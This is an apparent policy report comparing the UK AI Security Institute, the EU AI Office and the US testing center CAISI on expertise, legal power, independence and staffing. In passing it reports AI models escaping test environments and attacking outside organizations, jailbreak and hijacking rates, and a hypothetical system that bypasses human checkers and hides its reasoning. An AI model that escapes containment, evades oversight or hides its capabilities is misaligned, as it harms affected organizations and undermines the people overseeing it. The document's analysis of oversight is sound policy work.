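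Neither version is close to becoming law. Labour promised in its election manifesto to bring in binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill by December 2025, and the committee was still asking for a bill eleven months later. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

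### The letter to the Prime Minister

On November 29, 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that people might lose the ability to control advanced AI. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day, when Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs.

The directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Current safety techniques had significant limitations, and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns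 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

AISI's own measurements supported the warning about speed. It had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months. The strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

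Burnham called the situation a dangerous tipping point and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its four principles, people would stay in control of AI, developers would be open about risks, independent experts could check their work, and the public would benefit. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and other countries may draw on its expertise.

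The government asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but it did not require them to. The one bill in the announcement, on cyber security, would cover data centers and IT providers and make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That should help Britain cope with AI-assisted attacks, but it would not give AISI access to any models. The announcement also cited £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defense, but that money came from the October budget, so it cannot have been a response to the letter.

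Expert staff without legal power can clearly get a prime minister's attention, but it is harder to say how much of the response was due to AISI. In the preceding week, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, and the letter is dated November 29. He might have acted without AISI, but he would have been relying on warnings from people who sell the technology.

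AISI's influence also depends on whether the government listens. It had published worrying test results for years while successive governments put off legislation. A prime minister uninterested in the subject could ignore its next warning, and AISI could do little about it. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to refuse Boeing a certificate, but the agency's managers overruled its engineers.

### Does voluntary access make AISI cautious?

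An institute that needs good relations with companies has a reason not to offend them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries in private. Many of them want more government intervention. But when AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the government said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

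Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. A company would be very unlikely to show an unreleased model to people who were free to describe it. AISI says it cannot publish all its methods because the work is sensitive, which is plausible for tests of hacking and biological weapons. Civil servants usually leave public recommendations to ministers.

AISI has also published unwelcome results, including the finding that testers could get around every system's safeguards. The November letter was blunt about the safety techniques the industry relies on. But criticizing an industry is easier than criticizing a company that might withhold its next model. The strongest evidence that AISI is too cautious would be a harsh finding about one company that it had softened or left unpublished, and the people who would know have signed non-disclosure agreements.

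De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence for the critics' view. He repeated Anthropic's explanation and mentioned AISI's "daily conversation" with the company. He may have been protecting relations with Washington as much as with Anthropic, but a regulator with legal powers could have demanded the model or a formal justification.

### What the EU can demand

According to the OECD, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024, before the AI Act entered into force that August. The Act gives the office three main powers over general-purpose models. Christoph (2026) lists them in order of severity in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

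The European Commission can first require a company to hand over documents, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model and its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk to society, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

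The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. A company that withholds information or refuses access to a model also risks a fine up to this maximum, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A company that refused AISI in the same way would face no penalty.

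The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The rules had already applied to companies for a year, during which the office could only work with them informally. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

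### Who works at the AI Office

Eunews (2024) reported in May that the office would have 140 staff. In 2026, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

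Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in late July, and tportal reported 37. The difference may come from departures or from who counts as staff. By any of these counts, AISI has more than twice as many technical specialists as the EU's safety unit has total staff.

The office's total of 140 staff overstates its enforcement capacity. Two of its six units, the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, do most of the enforcement. They had 71 people between them when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which implies roughly 30 to 35 in the compliance unit. The other half of the office works mostly on areas such as robotics research, innovation policy and public uses of AI.

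The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring companies, but this may describe either the planned posts or the existing safety unit.

Even 110 people would be fewer than several observers think necessary. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These figures are educated guesses, since no regulator has done this job before.

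The office also took a long time to find leaders. Its safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU digital policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty a year after applications closed in December 2024, but Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, held it by the time enforcement began. The office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

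Transformer attributed the slow hiring partly to pay and partly to procedures that take months, during which candidates accept other jobs. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Legal power does not seem to have given the EU much of an advantage in recruiting, though AISI's larger budget makes the comparison unfair.

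### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. In one set, the office asked developers, including those of some of the world's most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

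In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

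In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which might begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not penalized either company.

One obstacle is legal, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could challenge this interpretation in court, and hiring more engineers would not settle that dispute.

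There is little evidence so far that staffing has limited enforcement. Bloomberg does not mention it as a reason for the possible delay, and the pace is normal for the Commission. When the EU's law on large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened its first case within months but issued no fines under the law during the first year, even though, as Christoph points out, it had a larger and more experienced team for that work.

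The steps taken so far have also needed relatively little technical skill. A lawyer can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data. It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI's test environment was secure enough by the standards of July 2026, and even harder to evaluate a frontier model whose maker disputes the result. Shortages of technical staff are more likely to slow the office in these harder tasks.

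A small team also has to leave some things undone. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The office has not done so yet, since its first requests also covered copyright. But its workload is growing, because it now supervises AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

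### National authorities

National authorities oversee most other AI systems, and each of the EU's 27 member states must designate and fund its own. These authorities began enforcing parts of the Act in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, which are likely to need the most technical work, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The delay is a sign that the EU wrote rules before it had the means to apply them. Christoph explains that the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and the system for checking products against them were ready. This partly supports the claim that hiring should come before regulation, but missing standards are a different problem from missing staff, and companies needed the standards as much as regulators did.

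Much less is known about the capacity of these national authorities than about the AI Office's. The closest precedent, the EU's data protection law, is discouraging. It also relies on national authorities, and critics have faulted some of them for inconsistent enforcement and a lack of resources. The AI Act avoids that problem for general-purpose models by having the Commission impose the fines, but it leaves most other AI products to national authorities.

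Regulatory sandboxes add to the work because an authority that runs one has to supervise a product while the company is still changing it. This can require more technical judgment than checking a finished product against a list. Every sandbox needs legal and fundamental-rights expertise, but a sandbox for a medical product would also need quite different specialists from one for a hiring tool, and a small country may struggle to employ both.

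These authorities must also compete with the AI Office, AISI and private companies for the same people. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, so extra hiring money alone would not be enough. National authorities might share specialists or borrow them from universities, but a borrowed specialist may also be advising one of the companies in the sandbox.

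| Body | Expertise | Legal power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | High: more than 100 technical staff who design and run their own tests | None: it depends on companies to provide models |
| EU AI Office | Moderate: about 40 people in the safety unit, most of them technical, plus a panel of 60 outside experts | High: it can demand documents and access, impose fines and order a model off the EU market |

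## Independence and continuity at the US testing center

To be useful to the public, government experts need the independence to publish results that politicians or companies would rather keep quiet. They also need continuity, staying long enough to build methods and use them repeatedly. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, has had trouble with both, although its technical staff have kept testing models.

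The power to dismiss government experts keeps them accountable but can also frighten them. That tension is manageable if politicians decide how to respond to a finding but not whether others may see it. Some details must stay secret, such as a working attack on unpatched software, but the person who decides what to withhold should not be someone the finding would embarrass.

Staff who stay can repair a flawed test and repeat it on later models. For example, the researcher Sayash Kapoor explained in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that older tests of an AI agent that books flights checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they missed serious mistakes along the way. CAISI has rated the hacking abilities of US and Chinese models on one scale since early 2025, and Chinese models have improved but consistently trailed, according to The Decoder's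 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A new team with new tests might have had to start those ratings over.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the center as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models, and NIST reported joint pre-release testing with the British institute during this period.

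In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US testing center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. But two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models since its founding, including after the name change.

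The center's duties are a bigger threat to its independence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If its staff published evidence that an American model was dangerous, they would give those governments a reason to regulate it.

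NIST has also left inconvenient AI research unpublished. In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and a private partner. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and weaknesses in a recent government standard for assessing AI. NIST finished its report near the end of Biden's term but did not release it after Trump took office. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes the report as one of several documents withheld because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. The exercise belonged to a NIST program separate from CAISI, so this is evidence about CAISI's parent agency more than about CAISI.

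### What CAISI's public evaluations contained

In its public evaluations, CAISI gives models from different companies the same tests. For a 2025 report, it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Some of these were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Private benchmarks are useful because a developer cannot easily train a model on their questions.

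NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- **Ability:** The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
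- **Jailbreaking:** With a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

A hospital choosing a model for an agent that reads patients' emails could use the hijacking result directly, and would have trouble getting an equally neutral comparison from the companies. But outsiders could not check everything, because CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out.

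The DeepSeek report is weak evidence of CAISI's independence, because the Trump administration wanted this result. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". The results may well be correct. A better test would be a report that Lutnick did not want to announce, such as one showing that a leading American model was easy to hijack.

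### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later after realizing he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and Transformer reported that its hostility to the company was part of the reason for his removal.

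There is a respectable argument for keeping a former Anthropic employee away from decisions about Anthropic's models. But Burns's career was publicly known, and the White House could have raised the conflict before he started. If having worked for a company the president dislikes disqualifies people, CAISI also loses part of an already tiny pool of candidates.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset. That makes the resignation less alarming, but it also means that no one who led CAISI after Burns left had expected to stay long. Raman was reviewing candidates in July, and the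 center still had no permanent head in early November.

### The end of public model reports

Political control over CAISI's publications tightened while Fall was in charge. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models before release. Within a week the web page about the agreement was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later reported that White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed an executive order on AI.

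The June order assigned classified testing of frontier models to the Treasury and two security agencies (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times' sources described a struggle over who should control testing and did not point to a particular finding that anyone wanted to hide.

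The halt was partial. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Kimi K3, also Chinese, scored 32% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while the leading US models scored 76%. Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

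Both exceptions concern Chinese models. Officials may have allowed only reports that made American companies look good. But the models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test them and had no confidential release plans to protect. Either way, the public learned much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of particular American ones.

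By August, members of Congress were asking why the public reports had stopped. CAISI has stopped publishing assessments of named models, which are the publications most likely to embarrass a company or the government. It still publishes other work, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of recent releases includes a CAISI draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which CAISI wrote with two security agencies and published in October. The guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, so continuity among its staff is still producing useful work.

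In June, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions within about three weeks. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators complained in August of a "black-box" process and asked for an unclassified explanation of the government's policy. A public summary of CAISI's results would have helped the senators judge whether the evidence justified the restrictions.

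### A link to the White House

CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, including the government's dealings with AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are the AI czar, Jay Clayton, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, along with the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of them comes from CAISI or NIST.

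In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The article does not name the office, so it is unclear whether the Force is involved. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter, which implies secrecy. Toh thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line makes interference harder to detect, because an official who phones staff to ask them to soften a paragraph may leave no record.

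Other people expect the link to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because distance from the White House did not make CAISI effective. Most of the people who shaped the June decision on Anthropic's models had access to the president. In July, according to NDTV, the administration left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software flaws. A test result is more likely to affect a decision if someone can explain it to the president's advisers beforehand.

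The record so far supports the critics. White House officials had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped public reports before anyone described a reporting line, so CAISI's formal place in the Commerce Department gave it little protection. There is also no sign yet that the new link has brought money. The link could still give CAISI more influence in private, but voters and Congress would then have to trust the White House's account of what the testers had found.

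### Staff and money

CAISI probably has fewer than about 80 employees. This estimate is based on Transformer's July report that AISI had more than three times as many staff, and on AISI's total of about 250 in August 2025. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISI but gave no number, so the current figure may be lower. The two directors' exits are the best documented. In July, Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety. The technical team therefore seems to have been more stable than the leadership, although a few departures could seriously damage a group this small.

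Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the 2026 total to about $15 million, which is still about a sixth of AISI's budget. A loan is also a poor basis for hiring long-term staff.

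H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says that is not enough for the work CAISI is supposed to do and thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed the higher figure in committee but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know the exact amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

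The gap between the two figures reflects House procedure more than disagreement about what CAISI needs. Transformer reports that a House rule caps the new money a bill can authorize for an agency, currently at $20 million. The Republican chair of the science committee, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

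OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI, which suggests that at least one leading developer finds the center's testing worth having. That support does not prove that CAISI is independent of the industry, since companies may prefer a civilian tester with voluntary agreements to security officials who might delay their releases.

### Where the bill stands

The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026, and the bill appears to have gone no further. It will expire if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

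Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Since Democrats on the committee voted for the bill and Lofgren wanted more money, a new version has a reasonable chance. But in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so it would still need some Republican support.

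A modest bill that only secures CAISI's position could pass by itself, or it could get caught up in a dispute between the main sponsors of AI legislation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a separate bill on frontier AI and may go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

### What a statute could protect

No statute currently establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename it or change its priorities. Both parties have a reason to want more protection for it. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, urges Congress to put CAISI into law and protect its current mission from political turnover. The institute worries that a future Democratic administration might impose diversity programs on the center. Democrats can cite what happened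 in 2026 as their own reason to protect it.

| | What a law could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and duties | Stop an administration from closing the center or rewriting its mission | Officials could give its work to another agency |
| Director | Require technical qualifications and set a deadline for filling the post | The president could probably still dismiss the director |
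| Publication | Require an unclassified summary of each assessment by a fixed date | Officials could classify the most important results |
| Money | Authorize a larger budget for several years | Congress could appropriate less than it authorized |
| Influence | Require agencies to consult CAISI before restricting a model | Officials could listen politely and ignore the advice |

H.R. 9363 would mainly address the first row. It would write CAISI's existing work into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Greater job security might help it recruit and keep researchers. But legal status alone would not have kept Burns in his job, because the White House could still have asked him to resign.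 Congress could try to limit dismissals, though the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision on the president's removal powers may make that difficult.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing that might delay a product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise. But its secretary also answers to the president, and a department used to handling secrets might publish even less.

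Making CAISI publish its results would do more for its independence than moving it. A law could require CAISI to send its full results to the White House and the relevant congressional committees at the same time, and to release a public summary that leaves out details an attacker could use. Officials could still try to influence the testers before they finished writing, but they could no longer keep an unwelcome finding from Congress by telling CAISI not to publish it.

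## Whether regulators need PhD-level AI researchers

The PhD-level standard is the proposal that regulators employ AI researchers with a doctorate or equivalent research experience. It does not specify how many an agency needs or what they should be in charge of. A minimum version would require every agency that regulates AI to employ at least one. A leadership version would put such researchers in charge of the technical work, and a majority version would require most of the technical staff to have these qualifications.

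Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* comes close to saying that regulators need PhD-level AI researchers in leadership. It argued that the office's lead scientific adviser should be a highly qualified AI scientist, and that the EU institutions were very unlikely to have one already. Before the AI Office was set up, Stanford professor Daniel Ho told a congressional committee that technical leadership was "so absolutely critical", according to Federal Times' *Ideas for AI in government are there. The people aren't, experts say* (2023).

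### What a doctorate shows

Someone with a doctorate in machine learning has spent several years designing experiments and defending the results to people looking for mistakes. This prepares them well to judge a company's evidence.

Suppose a company adds safeguards to a model and reports that the model now solves 8 of 20 hacking tasks, down from 12. An official who has taken a statistics course can work out that this difference could easily be chance, while a drop from 120 to 80 out of 200 almost certainly isn't. But even the larger test doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to hack or has only become more likely to refuse, and a determined user might get around the refusals. People who have run such experiments are much more likely to ask which of these happened.

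A doctorate is weak evidence of several other skills that oversight needs. One is security engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many excellent researchers, but models at both companies still got out of their test environments. Another is investigation. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers. Four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave them usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the electricity grid, in each case within 12 hours. Graduate programs in machine learning don't teach undercover work, how to run a team, or which documents an agency may lawfully demand.

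The subject of the doctorate matters too. Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the EU AI Office's safety unit, has a doctorate in neuroscience, so he would meet a rule that required only a doctorate. He may be very good at the job, but meeting that rule would not show that he is.

Many of the people who build frontier models would not meet a strict PhD requirement. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*, and about half had no machine learning experience when they joined. Some never went to college. Engineers have co-authored all the company's papers, often as first author. These claims come from a careers page meant to encourage applicants, and Anthropic has also advertised a research post that lists a master's degree or PhD among its qualifications. Half is still a very high share for any workplace, so research training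 is probably useful, but an agency that required PhDs would rule out the other half.

Adding "or equivalent" to a PhD requirement could make these people eligible. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, has asked for a PhD or "equivalent commensurate professional experience and/or qualifications". An agency that uses such wording has to decide what counts as equivalent, which is hard if it has no researchers yet.

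### What the testing institutes ask for

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a general rule requiring a doctorate. CAISI went further when it advertised for technical staff to develop new ways of evaluating frontier models, stating that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position." Applicants need at least a year of specialized experience in machine learning or software engineering, at a level that depends on the grade. Unpaid work counts, so a doctoral student's research might qualify even though the degree would not.

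This may reflect civil service rules more than CAISI's opinion of doctorates. The center was hiring under the federal job category for IT specialists, which also required applicants to demonstrate "customer service".

Its other notices vary with the work:

- **Research scientist:** CAISI wanted a record of peer-reviewed publications and experience of carrying out AI research from start to finish. This is the PhD-level standard in all but name.
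- **Agent security:** CAISI accepted a year spent building software for evaluating, training or deploying models, researching attacks on machine learning systems, or dealing with cybersecurity threats to AI.
- **Technical guidelines:** CAISI would take a PhD or three years of graduate study in place of experience. The work includes negotiating technical issues and dealing with standards organizations.

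UK AISI's job notices list skills instead of degrees. Its notice for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, called for hands-on work with biological AI models, a strong machine learning background and enough biology to judge whether a result makes sense. The role also required noticing when people were reading too much or too little into results. Most people learn these skills during a doctorate, but AISI didn't require one. The new hire would join a team that includes virologists, software engineers, behavioral scientists and policy specialists.

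UK AISI wanted a good software engineer who thinks like an attacker for a security engineering post that closed in July, and it valued ability and promise more than "a long security CV", according to its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. Applicants to its team that tests whether models behave as intended needed to have done at least one substantial research project, at every level from junior to principal, according to Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

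AISI can ignore degrees because it can test people directly. Applicants for the biology post do a take-home exercise and then discuss it with one of the institute's specialists. But a ministry hiring its first AI expert has nobody who can mark the exercise. The Institute for Law & AI found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate specialists. A personnel officer can at least check a doctorate and a list of publications. The PhD-level standard therefore makes most sense for an agency's first two or three hires, who can then judge later applicants by their work. Alternatively, the ministry could ask a university or an institute like AISI to mark the exercise.

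### Nine kinds of AI security expert

The Institute for Law & AI has also classified the technical specialists the US government might need in an AI crisis. The summary has eight categories, but the detailed version has nine because it lists security engineering separately.

| Category | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model behaves as it does, and how to control it |
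| Security engineering | Protecting data centers and a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Designing tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Multi-agent interactions | Detecting collusion or runaway feedback between AI agents |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Tracking a model in use, rolling it back or shutting it down |
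| Adversarial defense | Removing backdoors and the effects of poisoned training data |
| Application-layer security | Stopping jailbreaks and abuse of a model's public interface |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing where data came from and who altered it |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Comparing security controls with standards, writing the formal case that a system is safe |

A doctorate might prepare someone for one or two of these. The needs also differ from crisis to crisis. The institute thinks a response would need specialists from two categories if hackers stole a model that was good at biological design and posted it online, and from six if a military warning system began to bypass its human checkers and hide its reasoning.

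The typology is a reasonable checklist for a regulator, but the institute built it for emergencies and deliberately included only technical AI specialists. A regulator preparing a decision that a company may challenge in court also needs lawyers, investigators and people who know the industry under threat.

### A review team for one frontier model

In the earlier example, a company reports that its new model cannot help an attacker break into a power grid. A team of ten could check this claim before release. The roles below are one possible way to divide the work.

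| Role | Work on the power-grid claim | AI research training needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Decides which results would prove the company wrong, signs the technical finding | Yes |
| Evaluation scientist | Sets the number of attempts and the computing budget, analyzes the results, looks for faults in the lead's design | Yes |
| Model-behavior researcher | Checks whether the model recognizes tests or hides what it can do | Yes |
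| Machine learning engineer | Gives the model tools and gets the best performance out of it | No |
| Security engineer | Builds the simulated network, keeps the model inside it, protects the company's secrets | No |
| Penetration tester | Attacks the simulated grid with and without the model's help, tries to get around its safeguards | No |
| Power-systems engineer | Judges whether the attack would work on a real grid | No |
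| Investigator | Compares the safety report with the company's internal records, interviews its staff | No |
| Lawyer | Establishes what the agency can demand and what would count as a violation | No |
| Review manager | Keeps the work on schedule, explains the finding to the officials who will decide | No |

Three of the ten roles need research training in AI. A team checking whether an AI model can help with biological weapons would replace the power engineer with a virologist, who would probably have a doctorate, but not in AI. Several of the other roles take just as long to learn. A penetration tester with ten years' experience would be harder to replace than a recent PhD graduate.

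The majority version of the standard could make this team worse, because at least one of the four practical technical specialists would also have to be an AI researcher, leaving fewer candidates to choose from. The minimum version would leave the team with a single researcher, whose mistakes nobody else could catch. Even a very good scientist can design a bad test, so the team needs someone else with the same training who is free to point that out.

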